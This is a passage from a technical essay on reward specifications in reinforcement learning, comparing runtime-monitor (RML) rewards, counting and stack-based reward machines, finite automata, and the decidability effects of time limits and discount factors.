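Main = {let v; arrive(v) ((serve | Main) ∧ (serve ≫ serve(v) all))}?

The question mark makes the whole block optional. Each arrival stores a visitor in a new variable v. The left side of the intersection requires one service for this arrival, mixed with any further arrivals. The right side requires the next service to be for v. If Anna arrives and then Ben, serving Anna removes her part of the specification and leaves Ben's. Franceschini proves that correct queue behaviour is not context-free, even with only two kinds of entry, so no pushdown reward machine can express this task in general. The remaining specification has one part per waiting visitor, so its length grows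 with the queue.

### Choices that depend on their order

To avoid backtracking, the monitor tries the left side of a choice first and discards the right side if the left accepts the event. This is harmless in the letter task, because the two sides start with different events. But (coffee office) ∨ (coffee desk) rejects "coffee, desk", because the monitor discards the right side after the coffee event. Even "coffee ∨ all", which appears to accept everything, rejects "coffee, office". Ancona, Mascardi and Ferrando (2020) acknowledge in *Can determinism and compositionality coexist in RML?* that this determinism makes monitors faster but the operators less intuitive.

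It also affects an argument about expressiveness. Donnelly and colleagues say that RML can encode every regular language because it has all the operators of regular expressions. But copying a regular expression operator by operator can change its meaning, as with the coffee and the desk. The conclusion is still correct because RML can express any deterministic finite automaton with one definition per state. In each state, at most one choice matches the next event, so the order of the choices doesn't matter.

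### From verdicts to rewards

After each event, the monitor gives one of four verdicts. "True" means the sequence satisfies the specification and so will every continuation. "Currently True" means the sequence satisfies the specification, but some continuation will not. "Currently False" means the sequence does not satisfy it, but some continuation will. "False" means no continuation can satisfy it. In the experiments, the reward was 100 for Currently True, 0 for Currently False and −40 for False.

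According to the appendix, the verdict True never occurs in the experiments and has no reward. But the published specification ends in "all", so by the paper's definition the verdict on success should be True. The monitor may leave the last step unexpanded until another event arrives. A designer who reuses these rewards should assign 100 both to True and to the verdict that the monitor returned on success in the experiments.

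RMLGym, an earlier framework by an overlapping team, gave the agent only a reward based on the monitor's verdict, which is non-Markovian when the agent cannot see the monitor's state. Donnelly and colleagues let the agent learn on the product, whose states pair an environment state with the remaining specification. The product has |S| · |W| states, where W is the set of all remaining specifications that can occur. In the letter task, W is infinite because n can grow without limit. Donnelly and colleagues suggest encoding the parameters as numbers in a vector for a neural network, but note that this does not restore a convergence guarantee. Their experiments use only tasks with a finite W.

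The agent also earns 10 whenever the remaining specification changes, and 2 the first time it meets a new pair. Donnelly and colleagues compare the first bonus to reward shaping, but unlike the shaping methods in the experiments on counting reward automata, it can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent on the letter task can collect a letter or deliver a coffee at every step. Ignoring the bonus for new pairs, collecting letters forever is worth 10/(1 − γ), and collecting one letter and then delivering a coffee is worth 10 + 110γ. With γ = 0.9, the value used in the experiments, these are 100 and 109, so the agent should finish. With γ = 0.95, they are 200 and 114.5, so the agent should never deliver a coffee. This problem doesn't arise in the experiments because the remaining specification can change only a limited number of times per episode.

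### Learning from a number on the grid

The experiments use the letter grid from the work on counting reward automata, except that the A cell shows a number N from 1 to 10. The agent has to visit A once, then B, then C, and then D exactly N times. Visiting a letter out of order ends the attempt. All methods use tabular Q-learning.

In the first test, the baselines are a counting reward automaton with plain Q-learning and the same automaton with counterfactual updates. With 20 runs per value of N, the results were:

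| N | RML monitor | Counting automaton | Counting automaton with counterfactual updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | learned, second fastest | learned, slowest | learned fastest |
| 4 to 10 | learned | failed | failed |

The counting automata failed for N above 3 because their designers had defined events only for the numbers 1 to 3, a limit that Donnelly and colleagues call arbitrary. Each number needs one transition that adds it to the counter, so seven more transitions would have covered the whole test. The RML specification handles any number with a single event type, which is convenient, but the failures don't show that the counting automaton has too little memory or learns badly. The reward scales also differed, since the automaton gave 1 for each correct step, including the last, while the monitor gave much more for finishing than for progress.

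With N at most 10, the task is also regular. A finite reward machine needs 33 states: one for waiting for A, ten each for waiting for B, waiting for C and counting the remaining D's, and two for success and failure.

The second test fixed N at 1 and compared the full design with RMLGym and a version without the bonus for changes. Over 1,000 episodes, both versions that showed the agent the monitor's state learned the task, but RMLGym did not do so reliably. The bonus generally sped up learning, but the version without it reached constant success slightly earlier.

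Part of RMLGym's poor result may come from its exploration rate. A grid search set the rate to start at 0.75 and shrink by 0.1% at a time. If it shrank once per episode, the agent still chose 28% of its actions at random at the end of training, in a task where one wrong letter means failure. The rate for the other two methods started at 0.4 and shrank by 1% at a time, so it would have been close to zero long before training ended.

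### Counting branches

Donnelly and colleagues also compare how much a designer has to write. In their example, the agent visits A some number of times N, then B, and then C if N is below a constant M, or D otherwise. They conclude that the number of states or counters representing different values of N grows in proportion to M for both finite reward machines and counting reward automata, while the RML specification stays the same size.

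The claim about counting automata is wrong, because a transition may add any whole number to a counter. The automaton can add M − 1 on the first A, then subtract 1 on each later A unless the counter is already zero. When B arrives, the counter is zero if and only if N is at least M, so one counter and a few control states are enough for every M.

The RML version keeps counting after N has passed M. For M = 3 and up to 100 visits to A, the monitor goes through 100 different states during this phase, while the counter takes three values. If N has no limit, W is infinite, although the task is regular. The learner therefore needs a larger table with the RML version, even though its specification is shorter.

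The published specification for this example, with M = 3, also swaps its two branches. It requires C when N is above 2.5 and D otherwise, so the sequence "A, B, C", which should succeed, gets the verdict False. No agent trained on this specification, so the error affects no result.

### What nobody can decide about a specification

Donnelly and colleagues leave the decidability of questions about RML monitors open. For the full language, the two-counter argument used for counting reward automata shows that the main checks are undecidable. The specification has one definition per program line, with the two counters as parameters. For example, a line that adds 1 to the first counter and a line that tests it become

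- L3⟨m, n⟩ = tick L4⟨m+1, n⟩
- L5⟨m, n⟩ = if m > 0 then tick L6⟨m−1, n⟩ else tick L9⟨m, n⟩

and the "halt" line becomes "empty". Some finite sequence satisfies L1⟨0, 0⟩ exactly when the program halts, so neither earnability nor equivalence on finite sequences is decidable.

Removing numbers from the language would not help. Consider a specification without parameters:

- Zero = zero Zero ∨ add Up Zero ∨ halt
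- Up = add Up Up ∨ subtract

Each Up stands for one unit that a later "subtract" must remove, and the claim "zero" is acceptable only when no Up is left. Two such specifications, each behind a filter for its own events, track the two counters, and a third checks the order of the program's lines. Their intersection again accepts a finite sequence exactly when the program halts, provided the program empties its counters first, which any program can do. Recursion and intersection are therefore enough to make the checks undecidable.

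To give the verdict False exactly when the definition requires it, a monitor would have to decide whether any continuation can succeed, which is undecidable. For example, suppose the specification is (coffee office) ∧ (coffee desk) and no place in the building is both an office and a desk. The correct verdict is False as soon as the agent gets the coffee, but a monitor that only rewrites the specification doesn't return False until the next event. Until then, the agent gets the reward for Currently False.

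The literature on RML concentrates on making monitors correct and fast. Franceschini proves that each event leads to at most one new remaining specification. He also proves algebraic laws, such as that "none ∨ φ" is equivalent to φ, which the implementation uses to shorten specifications that would otherwise grow with every event. He leaves a complete theory of equivalence to future work. The laws can prove some specifications equivalent, but by the construction above, no set of laws can decide every case. Franceschini excludes generic definitions that take other generic definitions as arguments, partly because they might make monitoring undecidable.

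### A program that reads events

An RML specification with arithmetic, conditions and recursion is close to an ordinary program that reads one event at a time. The published syntax does not guarantee that the program finishes with one event before the next. It forbids a definition that only renames another, such as X⟨n⟩ = Y⟨n+1⟩, but allows the same call inside an "if". A specification can therefore loop forever after a single event, like a counting reward automaton with silent moves. Requiring every recursive call to come after an event prevents this, and all three specifications of Donnelly and colleagues meet this requirement after their first line. *Can determinism and compositionality coexist in RML?* reports that monitors can check queues in time linear in the length of the sequence.

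RML has a usable notion of state, unlike the symbolic reward machines of Zhou and Li, whose guards are arbitrary functions of the whole history. The monitor can process an event from any remaining specification, not only the actual one, so counterfactual updates are possible for every remaining specification that has occurred in training. Donnelly and colleagues list such updates as future work.

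A designer can also try to recover a finite reward machine by search. Starting from the main definition, a program applies every possible event to every remaining specification it has found, simplifies the results and stops when nothing new appears. The search never ends for the letter task, but for the number task with N up to 10 it ends after a few dozen specifications, and all five checks then apply to the result.

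## What a time limit or a discount factor restores

The undecidability proofs for counters, stacks and recursive specifications all use episodes that can last for any number of steps. Training episodes usually end after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and under a fixed time limit all five checks become possible again in principle. But each answer then holds only for that time limit, and with a stack the calculation soon becomes too large.

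### Unrolling a machine

Suppose that no episode lasts longer than H steps and that the environment is finite, so that only finitely many labels can occur. A program can then list every configuration that the machine can reach:

1. Start the list with the initial configuration.
2. For every configuration on the list and every possible label, run one machine step, note the reward, and add the resulting configuration to the list.
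3. Repeat the second step until it has run H times.

The original machine can be unrolled into an ordinary reward machine whose states are the configurations reachable within H steps. The two machines give the same rewards in every episode of at most H steps. For the automaton that runs a two-counter program, unrolling means running the program for H steps to see whether it halts.

Unrolling the machine up to a time limit requires every step to finish and to have finitely many possible results. If the machine can loop forever on silent moves, the program that unrolls it may never finish either. Because a step's results must be finite, real-valued waits still need regions, and a formula whose variable may jump to any larger number still needs a solver. A time limit also doesn't make a continuous environment finite.

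With a time limit, almost any reward machine can be unrolled into a finite one that has a state for every possible history. This includes Zhou and Li's symbolic reward machines, whose guards can be arbitrary programs that read the whole trajectory, as long as each guard always returns an answer.

### How large the unrolled machine gets

The table counts the possible memory contents when one step changes each counter by at most 1 or pushes at most one symbol.

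| Memory | H = 10 | H = 20 | H = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One counter | 11 | 21 | 101 |
| Two counters | 121 | 441 | 10,201 |
| Stack with two symbols | 2,047 | 2,097,151 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Stack with four symbols | 1,398,101 | about 1.5 × 10¹² | about 2.1 × 10⁶⁰ |

On a grid of 100 cells with three control states, each number is multiplied by 300. Two counters at 100 steps then give about 3 million configurations, which a laptop can list in seconds. The two-symbol stack at 20 steps gives 629 million, which take about 5 gigabytes at eight bytes each, and the four-symbol stack at 10 steps gives slightly fewer. The four-symbol stack at 20 steps would need about 3.5 million gigabytes, and no computer can list the configurations of either stack at 100 steps.

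With two stack symbols, each additional step doubles the number of possible stacks, so faster hardware adds only a few steps to the feasible time limit. Saturation can still decide whether a stack machine's reward can be earned, because it never lists the stacks.

### An answer for one time limit

One of the single-counter machines gives its first reward after 110 letters and 110 coffees. If the agent handles one item per step, a check with a limit of 200 steps will find no way to earn the reward, but a check with a limit of 300 steps will find one. Similarly, two machines that agree on all sequences of up to 200 events may differ on a longer one. A designer who raises the time limit has to repeat every check.

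With one counter, there is a time limit long enough that a reward that can't be earned within it can't be earned at all. A search can ignore counter values above n², which left 68,962 configurations in the example with 20 cells and two control states. A shortest path never visits the same configuration twice, so if no behaviour earns the reward within 68,962 steps, none ever will. With a stack, the sufficient limit can be exponentially large, but an algorithm can still calculate it. With two counters, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient limit for every machine, because we could then solve the halting problem by checking each machine up to its limit.

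The best behaviour can also depend on the time limit. With unlimited time, the courier with one parcel did best on the town road. If he has time for only one or two trips, the river road is better, because a single trip succeeds there with probability 0.65, compared with 0.4 on the town road. With three trips, the town road gives a success probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65² = 0.6535, slightly more than 0.65.

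The learner therefore needs to know how many steps are left. The product that Bester and colleagues define has no step count, so a policy on it cannot switch roads as the deadline approaches unless the environment state includes the time. Adding the step count makes the Q-table up to H times larger.

### The truncation bound

Many learning problems have no time limit but do have a discount factor γ below 1. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The rewards after the first N steps then add at most

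γᴺ + γᴺ⁺¹ + γᴺ⁺² + … = γᴺ / (1 − γ)

to the return. For an error of at most 0.01 with γ = 0.99, γᴺ must be at most 0.0001, and the smallest such N is 917. With γ = 0.9, 66 steps are enough, and with γ = 0.999 it takes 11,508. If the machine gives only a single reward of 1 per episode, the bound falls to γᴺ, and 459 steps are enough for γ = 0.99.

Ignoring everything after step N changes the return of every policy, and therefore the best return, by at most 0.01. An algorithm can therefore unroll the machine for N steps and work backwards from the last step, choosing the best action each time. This works even for two-counter machines, which can simulate any program. With γ = 0.99, there are 918² = 842,724 pairs of counter values for each environment state and control state, so the calculation is long but feasible. With a two-symbol stack, even γ = 0.9 leads to about 1.5 × 10²⁰ possible stacks.

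The same bound shows when clipping a counter is safe. Without discounting, ignoring new parcels above a maximum of 1,000 raised the courier's chance of success from 2/3 to 1. With γ = 0.99, the clipped and unclipped models behave identically for the first 917 steps, so their best returns differ by at most 0.01.

In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) extend this idea to agents that do not know the environment's probabilities. They call an objective uniformly continuous if, for every error ε, there is a number of steps N such that any two infinite sequences with the same first N steps have values within ε of each other. They prove that every such objective is PAC-learnable if the learner can look up its exact value for any sequence. If a program can compute the value to any precision, the learner also needs only finite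 computation.

Their example is an ordinary reward machine with discounting. But the proof only needs to run the machine for N steps, so it also covers counters and stacks if every machine step finishes and the rewards are bounded. Undiscounted formulas such as F coffee do not satisfy the condition, because the first coffee may take more than N steps to arrive, however large N is. The three authors had earlier proved that objectives in linear temporal logic over infinite sequences are not PAC-learnable.

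The published formula for N divides by log₂ γ rounded up to a whole number, which is 0 for every γ between 1/2 and 1. Using the unrounded logarithm fixes this error. The method in the proof is also far from practical because it treats every history as a separate state, and the three-cell building with two moves has about 2 × 10⁵¹ histories for 66 steps. A learner that knows the machine can replace the history with the machine's configuration, and two counters have only 67² = 4,489 pairs of values.

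### Why "is it above zero?" stays undecidable

The two-counter program again runs one instruction per tick, with a reward of 1 at "halt". If the reward comes after T earlier steps, the discounted return is γᵀ, and if the program never halts, the return is 0. The return is positive exactly when the program halts, so no algorithm can decide whether the return is positive.

An algorithm can still approximate the return to within any chosen error. Suppose γ = 0.99 and T = 2,000, so the return is about 0.000000002. An algorithm that simulates only the first 917 steps outputs 0, which is correct to within 0.01. As the allowed error shrinks, the algorithm simulates more steps and eventually reaches the reward. If the program never halts, the output is 0 every time, and no finite number of these outputs proves that the return is exactly 0. Whether the return is positive is therefore only semi-decidable.

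Without discounting, the return was either 1 or 0, which ruled out even a rough approximation. Discounting makes a very late reward almost worthless, so the algorithm can ignore it without a large error.

*Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) uses the standard definition of an approximate question, in which either answer counts as correct if the value lies within ε of the threshold. With discounting, one can always answer such a question by computing the value to within ε and comparing the result with the threshold.

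The same pattern appears in problems where the agent sees only part of the environment's state. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) study a version in which an adversary also chooses the transition probabilities from a given set. Whether the agent can guarantee an expected total reward above a threshold is decidable with a time limit and undecidable without one. With discounting, an algorithm can approximate the best guaranteed value to any precision, but the threshold question is still undecidable.

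The long-run average reward cannot even be approximated, because no finite number of early steps determines it. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves this for agents that cannot observe the state at all. A two-counter machine that gives a reward of 1 on every step after the program halts has the same problem, since its average is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't.

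For stack machines with discounted rewards, whether an algorithm can compare the best return with a threshold depends on the threshold. Discounting doesn't affect whether a reward is earnable, so saturation can still decide whether the best discounted return is above zero. But Hahn and colleagues note that their undecidability proof carries over to discounted rewards. The proof uses a probabilistic automaton that stops with a fixed probability at every step. No algorithm can decide in general whether such an automaton accepts some word with probability at least 1/2, although "sufficiently deep" unrolling approximates the best discounted return.

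Some exact questions about discounted rewards are unsolved even without a machine. The target discounted-sum problem is to decide whether some infinite sequence, in which each reward is one of two given values, has a discounted total of exactly t. If γ is at least 1/2, the answer is yes for every t between the smallest and largest possible totals, so the hard cases have smaller discount factors. According to *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026), the problem is still open. For a random process without choices, the same paper approximates the probability that the total passes a threshold, but leaves open whether an algorithm can compute it exactly.

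### A discounted return is not a probability

Maximizing discounted return does not always maximize the probability of reward. Suppose a safe route always earns a reward of 1 after 100 steps, and a risky one earns it with probability 1/2 after 10 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the safe route is worth 0.37 and the risky one 0.45, so the agent takes the risky route. Raising γ to 0.999 reverses the choice, but with two counters no algorithm can compute in general how close to 1 γ has to be.

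For a two-counter machine in a finite environment, the position is as follows.

| Question | Time limit H | Discount factor, no time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the reward earnable? | decidable for H | undecidable |
| What is the best probability of reward? | computable for H | no algorithm can approximate it |
| What is the best discounted return? | computable for H | computable to any given error |
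| Are two machines equivalent, or does one include the other? | decidable for sequences of up to H events | undecidable |
| Can counterfactual updates cover every configuration? | yes | only those within N steps, with a small error |

The equivalence check has an approximate version. If two machines with rewards between 0 and 1 give the same rewards for the first 917 steps of every sequence, their discounted totals never differ by more than 0.01 when γ = 0.99. Machines that pass this test can still reward different behaviour after step 917.

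### The case for staying with finite machines

Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi (2026), in *CEDAR*, defend finite automata on similar grounds. Their system of the same name turns instructions such as "collect diamonds but sleep at night" into automata for an agent in Minecraft. A language model judges which event sequences fit the instruction, a learning algorithm builds an automaton from its answers, and failed runs in the game correct the automaton. The automata control the agent instead of rewarding it, but the argument is about event sequences, so it applies equally to rewards.

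The argument assumes that every numeric condition is available as one of finitely many yes-or-no events, such as "has 3 cobblestones", and that every subtask succeeds or fails within H events. The event sequences that complete a subtask then form a regular language, and chaining subtasks or adding constraints to them keeps the language regular.

With a time limit of H steps, every set of possible event sequences is regular, because finitely many events allow only finitely many sequences of length up to H, and every finite set of sequences is regular. But this argument gives no useful bound on the size of the automaton. With ten events and H = 20, there are more than 10²⁰ possible sequences, though the smallest automaton is usually far smaller than that.

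Where the count is stored also matters. "Has 3 cobblestones" works because the game keeps an inventory, so the automaton doesn't have to count. Without such a record, splitting the strict letter task into "collect letters" and "deliver coffees" does not help, even though each subtask can be short, because the second subtask needs the number of letters from the first and chaining does not pass it on.

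Chen and colleagues say their approach does not suit unbounded counting, arbitrary data structures, or long-range memory that the recorded events do not capture. For these they suggest counter automata, visibly pushdown automata or recursive state machines.

Their experiments suggest that many everyday instructions need very little memory. The learned automata had nine states for sleeping at night, five for mining only at night and two for staying in one forest. In the sleeping task, CEDAR found a diamond and followed the rule in all five runs. Two agents that write their own code, each tested with and without automatic rule checks, never did both in the same run. For five crafting tasks, automata designed by hand succeeded in 49 of 50 runs, and a problem with the game map caused the one failure. None of these tasks requires the agent to remember a number that the game does not store, so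 the results provide little evidence about tasks like the letter task.

Chen and colleagues also note that the automaton may silently omit part of an instruction if the necessary event is missing. Unrolling a counter machine avoids this problem only if its designer has chosen the right events.

Levina and colleagues also rely on bounded numbers. Their work on the box deliveries shows that unfolding can exhaust a computer's memory even when every number in the task is small.

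Donnelly and colleagues object that a finite reward machine exists for each single N but none exists for all N. Bester and colleagues also see an advantage in counters because their automaton stays the same while the finite machines grow with the task. A time limit answers the first objection by capping N. For the strict letter task with one event per step, 102 states are enough for 100 steps. A limit of 200 steps requires a new machine with 202 states, whereas the counting automaton stays the same and only its unrolled version must be rebuilt and rechecked.
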